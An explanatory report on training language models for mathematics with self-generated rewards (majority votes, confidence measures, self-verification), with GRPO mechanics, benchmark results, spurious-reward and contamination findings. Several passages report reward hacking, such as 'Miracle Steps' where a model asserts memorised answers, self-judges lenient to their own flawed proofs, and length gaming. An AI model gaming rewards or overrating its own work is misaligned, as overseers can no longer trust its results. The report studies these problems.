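# Training language models on mathematics with rewards they give themselves

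## What is a self-generated reward, and what does it replace?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit it with taking language models from poor to near-perfect results within a year on mathematics contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The scores used in that training were answer-key rewards, which a program assigned by comparing the final answer in each solution with a known correct one and giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

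A self-generated reward replaces the comparison with an answer key. Developers compute it from the model's own outputs, probabilities or written verdicts, and leave the rest of the training procedure unchanged. This lets them train on any problem that can be stated, even if no one has solved it. But the reward doesn't directly measure correctness, so it helps only to the extent that the agreement among the model's answers, its confidence or its judgment correlates with being right.

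### How the training works

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It therefore assigns a probability to every solution it might write for a given problem. In this role, the model is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two attempts at the same problem can differ, and training depends on that variation.

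The aim is to find weights that make the average reward as high as possible. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give the standard rule for changing the weights, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $x$ is the problem and $y$ is a solution the policy wrote. The advantage $A(y)$ is the reward for $y$ minus the policy's average reward on $x$. The term after $A(y)$ is the change in the weights that would make $y$ more probable, so a solution becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

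Nobody knows that average exactly, so it has to come from an estimate. The widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and compares each with the rest:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An earlier method trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the average reward. GRPO instead computes the average from a group of solutions to the same problem, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* run. Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage, so a bad step in a rewarded solution is reinforced as much as a good one.

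Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and some researchers think it is a mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that it gives extra weight to problems the policy almost always or almost never solves, and they dropped it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with 0-or-1 rewards the GRPO update for a problem scales with the standard deviation, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose solutions all get the same score. They estimated that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. The calculation is the same wherever the scores come from, and scores that differ produce an update even when they are wrong.

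Many training runs also include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that a learned model of human preferences is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy producing such text. A rule that compares final answers doesn't have this limitation, so they leave the penalty out. Self-generated rewards would seem to have a similar limitation, since votes or verdicts that track correctness in the starting model may stop doing so once the weights have changed. Shafayat and colleagues kept a light KL penalty in their majority-vote training, with a coefficient of 0.001 where *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

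### Why do without an answer key

The most obvious reason to replace answer keys with self-generated rewards is cost. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic checking still requires human labour, because every new problem needs its own answer, and those answers are expensive in expert fields. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that as models reach or pass human experts in a specialised field, reliable answers become hard to get at any price. Open problems have no known answer to check against.

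Proofs are a separate case because they have no final number to compare, so somebody has to read them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls expert grading the gold standard but says that its cost and slowness limit research. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 expert judges spent four weeks grading 5,062 proofs, mostly at high-school competition level. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, took 48 evaluators more than 1,000 hours. By comparison, Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each of 16 problems at every training step. Ten steps produced about as many solutions as the whole Open Proof Corpus contains, and their runs lasted hundreds of steps.

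A model can also reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked for a valid proof as well as a correct final answer, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 8%, but that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in a small model trained on an answer-key reward. In one solution, the model tries two guesses that fail, then states the correct pair of functions without deriving it. They call such jumps Miracle Steps and suspect that the model is recalling memorized answers. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% of the problems where the reasoning was unsound in other ways. They also tested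 larger models on 32 problems chosen because the small model's right answers to them had all used unsound reasoning. GPT-5 gave right answers with bad reasoning at a rate of 13.8%, and o4-mini at a rate of 48%. These rates are not negligible, though the choice of problems makes them higher than typical.

Mang and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. An answer key can therefore be hacked, but only by solutions that end in the correct answer. This weakness is little reason to prefer most self-generated rewards, because a majority vote also depends only on final answers, and a confidence score does not check the logic. Of the usual substitutes, only a written verdict on the whole solution is meant to catch a Miracle Step.

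### Votes, certainty and verdicts

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients (2026)* lists the reward sources that researchers have tried: majority votes, confidence or entropy, and a model's judgments of its own responses. For a majority-vote reward, the policy solves the problem several times, and the most common final answer becomes a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct although nobody has checked it. Solutions that end in that answer get 1 and the others get 0. A certainty reward is higher when the model's token probabilities are more sharply peaked. Yang and colleagues warn that a probable solution is one the policy tends to write, not necessarily a correct one. For a self-verification reward, the model or a copy of it reads a solution and writes a judgment, which a program turns into a number.

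He et al. class self-verification as an external reward because, they argue, it exploits the difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking an answer. In this report it counts as self-generated, because the verdict still comes from the model.

The grader's relation to the policy also matters. The grader can be a separate model, which avoids having the policy confirm its own mistakes, but *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that such a judge takes a lot of computation, is sensitive to the wording of its instructions and can pass its own biases into the training. It can also be a frozen judge, whose weights stay fixed during training even if it began as a copy of the policy. Its standard and its weaknesses then stay the same while the policy changes. Or the policy can grade itself as a shared-weight judge, so that every update to the policy also changes the grader. Votes and certainty normally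 come from the current policy, so they change with it too, although *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, also describes a certainty reward computed by a frozen scorer.

### One problem, eight samples

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 7, and eight samples from the policy end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 7 and 5. The table gives each answer's reward and advantage, which here is the reward minus the group average, without the optional division.

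| Final answer | Samples | Answer-key reward | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 7 (correct) | 3 | 1 | +0.625 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the answer key, three of the eight solutions earn 1, so the average reward is 0.375 and each 7 scores 0.625 above it. With the vote, the four 12s earn 1 and the average is 0.5. The samples and the update rule are the same in both cases, but the key makes 7 more likely and the vote makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of these differences but not their signs. If the policy were sampled on the same problem again after the majority-vote update, 12 would probably win by a larger margin, and a run can begin to collapse this way.

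A certainty reward depends on the probabilities of the tokens in each solution, so it cannot be calculated from the final answers. A solution that reaches 12 with high certainty could score higher than one that reaches 7 with low certainty. A judge's written verdict could approve or reject either answer. If the judge approved all eight solutions, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

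Two common measures of accuracy give different results on this problem. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample, which the eight samples put at 3/8, or 37.5%. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples, and maj@8 here is zero. The majority vote is usually more accurate than a single sample, which is why researchers tried training on it.

The example is also harsher than the typical case, because its wrong answers agree with one another. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which, at the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the eight samples had been 12, 12, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11, the label would still have been wrong, but six of the eight solutions would have correctly received a reward of 0. In the original example, only the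 solution ending in 5 gets the reward the answer key would have given it. Correct rewards don't guarantee a useful update, however, because even with the more varied answers, training would make only the two solutions ending in 12 more likely.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope behind all of this is that a model can recognise a good solution more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned that hope into a quantity, the generation-verification gap. Take a policy $f$ with average accuracy $J(f)$. Let a grader $g$ score its solutions, and reweight the policy towards those that score well, for instance by discarding everything below a threshold. Then

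$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ reweighted by } g) - J(f)$$

On the eight samples, a grader that keeps only the majority answer lowers accuracy from 3/8 to 0, a gap of −0.375. A grader that accepts the three 7s and one 12 raises it to 3/4, a gap of +0.375. The actual gap is an average over many problems, so it can be positive even if the grader fails badly on some of them.

Checking may be easier than solving in mathematics generally but not for a particular model on a particular set of problems, so whether the gap is positive has to be measured. On school and competition mathematics, Song and colleagues found no gap for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B with nearly every checking method they tried, even though those models solved a fair number of the problems. Where a gap did exist, a few rounds of self-improvement eliminated it. Shao and colleagues say they trained a dedicated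 verifier because there was no gap for proofs in ordinary language. Models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. *The Future of Facts (2026)* cites work in which models are better at producing than at verifying.

### Two things called self-preference

The worry that a self-graded model will come to prefer itself may mean either of two things. One is that training favours answers the model already finds likely. He and colleagues argue that all rewards based on votes or certainty do this through sharpening, which moves probability onto outputs the model favoured from the start. In the example, the 12s become more likely because there are more of them. The reward doesn't depend on who wrote the answers, and no other model's answers are involved.

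The other is self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Testing for it requires solutions of matched quality from other people or models. In a comparison that comes close to this test, Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 judged its own proofs correctly 76.9% of the time and proofs by three other models between 84.8% and 87.8% of the time. Two of the other three judges were also least accurate on their own work. They conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. That is plausible, but accuracy doesn't distinguish lenient errors from severe ones, and a model's own proofs may be harder to judge. Shao and colleagues observed leniency more directly. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when an external verifier easily found flaws. They do not report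 there how the same model treated equally flawed proofs by others.

A policy trained on majority votes can sharpen until it gives the same answer to a problem every time, without ever judging another model's solution. A frozen judge can overrate its own proofs before any training, so evidence of one problem is not evidence of the other.

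## How do agreement and confidence become rewards?

GRPO needs one number for each solution. An agreement reward compares the solution's final answer with those of other samples, while a certainty reward uses the probabilities the policy assigned to that solution's tokens when writing it. Agreement works only where a program can extract and match final answers, so it suits competition problems but not proofs. Certainty can score any text, including code, where two correct programs may look very different.

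### Counting votes

Researchers trained models on votes before they used votes as a reward in reinforcement learning. In 2022 Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own solutions that ended in the majority answer. In 2024 Prasad and colleagues, in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, built preference pairs from a solution whose answer had many votes and one whose answer had few, and trained the model to prefer the first.

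*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the vote inside reinforcement learning, with a new vote each time a question comes up. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the method adapts a model to the same questions it will be tested on, without their answers. For each question, the method works as follows.

1. The policy writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answer $a_j$ from each solution and counts the answers. The commonest one becomes the pseudo-label $\hat a$.
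3. Half of the solutions, 32, go forward to training. This makes the update cheaper, while the label still rests on all 64 votes.
4. Each of the 32 gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and changes the weights.

In symbols, the label and the reward are

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{64} \mathbf 1[a_j = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf 1[a_i = \hat a]$$

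Zuo and colleagues went through the 2024 AIME questions 80 times in this way, and through the much larger MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 10 times. The winning answer doesn't need a majority. For the starting model on AIME, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. Shafayat and colleagues use the same reward and call their method Self-Rewarded Training.

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. After TTRL on the AIME 2024 questions, its pass@1 on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. After TTRL on the MATH-500 questions, its pass@1 on them rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Models from other families gained less. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, although it improved on easier problems.

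Practising on the test questions isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, because the training never uses the answers. But the scores measure how well a model adapts to a known set of questions, not how well it would do on new ones. Zuo and colleagues partly address this by testing each trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the other benchmarks, where it also improved. They also trained the model on MATH-500 with the true answers. This leaks the test, so it should give about the best results that training on those questions can produce. The accuracy curve from training with majority votes stayed close to the curve from training with the true answers.

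More surprisingly, TTRL can make a model's single answers more accurate than the majority votes it started with. Fine-tuning once on majority-approved solutions is naturally limited to the starting model's majority accuracy, because the labels never improve. After TTRL training, a 1.5-billion-weight model's single-sample accuracy on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) was more than 20 percentage points higher than its majority-of-16 accuracy before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting, since a better policy produces better labels. Updating the model on one question also changes its answers to others, so a wrong answer that wins one vote can lose a later one.

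### Rewarding the size of the cluster

Majority voting gives the same reward to every answer except the most common one. In the earlier example with four 12s, three 7s and one 5, the 7s and the 5 all get zero, although 7 has three times the support of 5. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this objection with a theorem that the majority-vote reward carries no more information about the true reward than the sampled answer does. The same is true of almost anything computed from an answer, so the theorem shows that voting can lose information but not how much it loses in practice.

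Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, reward the losers in proportion to their support. Their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), sorts the $G$ sampled solutions into clusters whose final answers mean the same thing. For mathematics a set of text-matching rules does the sorting. For questions with free-form answers, a separate 1.5-billion-weight model decides whether two answers are equivalent. The reward for a solution is the share of samples in its cluster $C(y_i)$:

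$$r_i = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

Among the eight samples, each 12 gets a reward of 0.5, each 7 gets 0.375 and the 5 gets 0.125. EMPO keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the advantages are +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. The majority-vote reward with the same division gives +1, −1 and −1. If 7 is correct, EMPO still makes it less likely, but its negative advantage is only about a quarter the size of the one from majority vote.

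The name comes from semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over the clusters:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of samples in cluster $c$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The eight samples have a semantic entropy of 0.97 nats, against zero if they all agreed and 2.08 if they all differed. Rewarding large clusters drives this number down.

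EMPO also skips questions whose semantic entropy is too high or too low. When it is too high, the samples agree so little that the largest cluster is hardly meaningful. When it is too low, the samples already agree, and Zhang and colleagues worry that further training would only make the model overconfident. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also addresses weak agreement, which it says can amplify noise. Its method rewards an answer only when the consensus meets a strict standard, and otherwise relies on marking some answers as wrong.

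Unlike TTRL, EMPO trained on questions separate from the tests: 20,000 from NuminaMath, a large public collection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, while GRPO with the answer key reached 46.8% on the same training questions. The 1.3-point lead comes from the 40-question AMC set, where the EMPO model solved three more problems. On the other four benchmarks together, EMPO was slightly behind. The lead is therefore not evidence that votes beat an answer key, and it is safer to treat the two methods as nearly tied in mathematics. The version that Zhang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives higher figures for EMPO, 33.7% before training and 51.6% after. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, a general Qwen2.5-7B reached 50.1% when trained with EMPO and 54.5% when trained with the answer key.

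### Measuring certainty

Zhang and colleagues trace the use of certainty as a training signal to Grandvalet and Bengio, who showed in 2004 that a classifier can become more accurate if it is trained to make more decisive predictions on unlabelled examples. Methods for language models apply the same idea to each token.

At position $t$ of a solution, the policy has a probability distribution $p_t$ over its whole vocabulary, which for the Qwen2.5 models contains about 150,000 tokens. The entropy of that distribution is

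$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use its negative as the reward. Their method, RENT, averages over the $T$ tokens of the solution:

$$r_{\text{RENT}}(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

A close relative, EM-RL, comes from Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. It has two versions, one built from token entropies and one from the probability of the whole solution:

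$$r_{\text{token}}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad r_{\text{sequence}}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The token and sequence versions have the same average over everything the policy might write, but they treat individual solutions differently. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The token version subtracts 0.325 whichever one the policy draws, because the entropy depends only on the distribution. The sequence version subtracts 0.105 for the likely token and 2.303 for the unlikely one. So the token version favours solutions that pass through positions where the next token is fairly certain, while the sequence version favours solutions made of likely tokens.

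Both EM-RL rewards are sums, although He and colleagues list them as averages. Each additional token can only lower these sums, so shorter solutions have an advantage regardless of their content. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tried the summed log-probability on a small Qwen model, and its solutions quickly became shorter and less accurate. When the average was used instead, another small model raised its reward by writing at excessive length.

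RLSC, the method of *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025), uses the probability itself, according to the formula in He and colleagues' survey:

$$r_{\text{RLSC}}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the sequence version of EM-RL without the logarithm, so it ranks solutions the same way but on a very different scale. A solution of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −53 and a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

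Zhao and colleagues' own method, Intuitor, rewards what they call self-certainty. It compares the policy's distribution with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$r_{\text{Intuitor}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

For a two-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is $-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.325$ nats and the self-certainty is $-\tfrac12(\ln 1.8 + \ln 0.2) = 0.51$. When both probabilities are 0.5, the entropy is at its maximum of 0.693 and the self-certainty is zero.

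The last of these measures is the gap between the two most likely tokens. He and colleagues attribute it to RLSF, a 2025 method by van Niekerk and colleagues, and write it as

$$r_{\text{RLSF}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}}\big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$$

where $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities at position $t$ and $M$ scales the sum. It covers only the tokens of the final answer, so the reasoning affects the score only through how certain it leaves the policy about that answer.

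| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 1.61 | 0.98 |

All three measures rank the same distribution as the most certain, but they differ in how much they reward further certainty. Raising the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.27 to a negative-entropy reward, which can never rise above zero, and raising it again to 0.999 adds only 0.05. The same two steps add 1.10 and 1.15 to self-certainty, which has no upper limit. This is because self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on how small the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. Zhao and colleagues prefer it partly because earlier work found it less biased towards long outputs than entropy.

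### How large were the gains?

The table gives the main mathematics result for each method with published scores before and after training. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Model | Training questions | Test | Before | After | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the test questions | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | no AIME run |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20,000 from NuminaMath | average of five | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
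| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 from MATH | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| EM-RL, token version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35,000 from NuminaMath | average of five | 24.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 and 43.9 |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | the test questions | MATH-500 | 76.2 | 82.3 | no run |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | the test questions | AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 27.0 | no run |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Three of the methods started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their developers reported different accuracies for it on MATH problems before training: 43.8%, 46.7% and 64.8%. Zhang and colleagues, who reported the highest figure, mention that adding an instruction to the prompt improved the untrained model's score. Because the starting score can change without any training, a rise after training may not reflect better mathematics.

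Intuitor has the most informative comparison, because Zhao and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-weight model with self-certainty, with votes and with the answer key under identical settings. The models trained with votes and with the answer key both finished at 63.6% on MATH-500, and the self-certainty model achieved about three quarters of their gain. After ten updates, which used 1,280 problems, the self-certainty model scored 61.8%, slightly above its final score. The answer-key model scored 59.6% at that point and kept improving.

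With larger models the difference disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0% with either Intuitor or the answer key, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 77.0% with Intuitor and 75.8% with the answer key. Training these models with the original settings broke down from the start, so Zhao and colleagues used a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 solutions per problem. OLMo-2, an open model outside the Qwen family, rose from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH with Intuitor, compared with 37.4% with the answer key.

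Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-RL with two runs that used an answer key, one trained with GRPO and the other with RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each solution with the average of the others. EM-RL's token version scored between these two runs at 42.9%, and its sequence version scored 41.6%. Training with a reward equal to the share of samples with the same answer, which is EMPO's reward without its filter, gave 40.7%. These differences are too small to establish a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues also used a validation set to stop all of these runs early, so a check outside the reward helped choose the final weights.

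Prabhudesai and colleagues did not compare RENT with training on an answer key, but they did train a second copy of each model with a reward for correct formatting alone, because a model can lose marks just by putting its answer in the wrong place. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME, the format reward accounts for 4.6 points of RENT's 16-point gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, it accounts for 3.9 of 4.8 points, so rewarding certainty added very little there. The researchers trained on the test questions for every benchmark except GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with its own training set. On GSM8K, the gains over the format reward were mostly within a percentage point, though Mistral-7B improved by almost 10 points.

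They also ran the TTRL and Intuitor rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for comparison. RENT had the best average over five benchmarks, 57.7% against 55.9% for TTRL and 55.5% for Intuitor, but without the 30 AIME questions, RENT and TTRL are level.

### Are likely answers right?

All these methods assume that a model's consistent or high-probability answers tend to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues state that a model is more likely to be right when it is confident, provided it is reasonably capable.

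A short calculation makes the assumption precise. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if a solution is correct and 0 if not, and suppose a small update multiplies the probability of each solution by $1 + \eta A(y)$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The policy's accuracy on that problem then changes by

$$\Delta = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(y), c(y)\big)$$

so accuracy rises exactly when the reward and correctness vary together. A real update is messier, because all problems share the same weights. But the formula shows which correlation counts. It has to hold among different solutions to the same problem. If a model is confident and accurate on easy problems and hesitant and inaccurate on hard ones, its confidence will correlate with accuracy over a whole benchmark. GRPO compares solutions only within a problem, so that correlation gives it nothing to learn from.

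For votes, the evidence from starting models is fairly direct. When TTRL training on AIME began, the most common answer was correct for 37% of the questions, nearly three times the model's pass@1 of 12.9%. Zuo and colleagues put more weight on the finding that 92% of the rewards in the same experiment were correct. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 87% of the model's solutions were wrong, so giving every solution a zero would also make about 87% of the rewards correct and would teach the model nothing.

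Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-certainty helped to pick good answers from several candidates for the same question, and picked better as the number of candidates grew. GRPO needs this kind of correlation, among answers to the same question. Before training, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the correlation between negative entropy and accuracy on three datasets. It was positive for most ways of choosing which tokens to count, and much stronger for the last part of a solution than for the first. Counting only the tokens of the final answer gave a low correlation, which casts some doubt on RLSF, although RLSF measures the gap between tokens rather than their entropy. The entropy correlations cover whole datasets, so some of their strength may come from differences in difficulty between problems.

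The assumption fails for some models. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average over the five mathematics benchmarks was 19.6%. Training with the token version of EM-RL raised it only to 19.9%, while training with an answer key raised it to 25.6%. The model could evidently learn from those problems, but its certainty didn't reliably indicate which solutions were good. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, its accuracy stayed near zero, probably because it couldn't follow the format of the prompt.

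Rewarding agreement also works less well on harder problems. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on each separately. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. They suggest that the model had too little prior knowledge of the hard problems for its majority answers to be reliable. The starting accuracies complicate that explanation. They were 25.9% on the easiest level and 22.3% on the hardest, which are close enough to suggest that something besides difficulty was also lowering the model's accuracy.

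Taking more votes doesn't correct a wrong majority. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer the policy gives most often. If that answer is correct, maj@k approaches 100% for the problem, and if a wrong answer is even slightly more common, it approaches zero. Yang and colleagues warn about correlated errors in rewards of this kind. Such errors can make a wrong answer the most common one, because samples from one model share its misconceptions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels can be trusted. Without one, the way to find out is to check a sample of the labels against known answers.

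## Do the gains show that the model learned mathematics?

A model can score higher on a mathematics test after training without getting better at mathematics. The training may bring out a useful habit that the model already had, or help it recall questions it saw during pretraining. The researchers may have scored the starting model too low. Or the model may only have learned to finish its answer and put it where the grading program reads it. These explanations overlap, and all are relevant to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which TTRL, EMPO and EM-RL used for their main results.

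### A coin flip also raises the score

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Share of the answer-key gain |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 | 93% |
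| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin flip, whatever the solution | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 47% |

Rewarding majority answers produced a 27.1-point gain, and rewarding answers by coin flip, which carries no information about any solution, produced a gain only 5.7 points smaller. The gain from majority answers is therefore weaker evidence for voting than it would be on its own.

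The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models barely improved when trained with the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. The two OLMo models gained significantly only from the answer key. When Shao, Li and colleagues ran TTRL itself on ten models, the Qwen models improved but few of the others did.

Part of the explanation is a habit peculiar to the Qwen2.5-Math models. In 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted its output, although it couldn't run the code. Of those solutions, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on any of the weak or uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions with code to around 90% or higher. When the researchers instead forced each solution to begin with a sentence about using Python, the model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered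 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Writing code can't account for all of the gains. When the researchers rewarded only solutions without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-majority reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They mention less repetitive writing as another behavior that training can bring out.

Coin-flip rewards probably strengthen particular habits because of a detail of GRPO called clipping, even though their average advantage is zero. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of solutions, and clipping limits how far these updates can move each token's probability. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. A positive advantage stops having an effect once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and a negative one stops once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. With random rewards,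 the updates cancel on average while $\rho$ is between these limits. Below $1-\epsilon$, only updates that raise the token's probability remain, and above $1+\epsilon$, only updates that lower it remain.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with $\epsilon = 0.2$. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit, 0.68, can take effect, and the updates that remain below it push the probability back up. A token with probability 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so their effects roughly balance. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely become even more likely.

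Experiments support this account, though not perfectly. When Shao, Li and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, but training became unstable and some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested a simpler case, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting policy preferred, while REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient, behaved as expected. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy rather than use any information in the reward. In February 2026 Shao, Li and colleagues revised their abstract to name clipping as the explanation, and added that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

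### The test questions may have been in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the tests before. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of questions completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
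| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Given the same fragments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model can guess how some questions end, but not half of them, and Qwen's figure on LiveMathBench was 2.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained the MATH-500 questions, often with their solutions. The main results for both TTRL and RENT are on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

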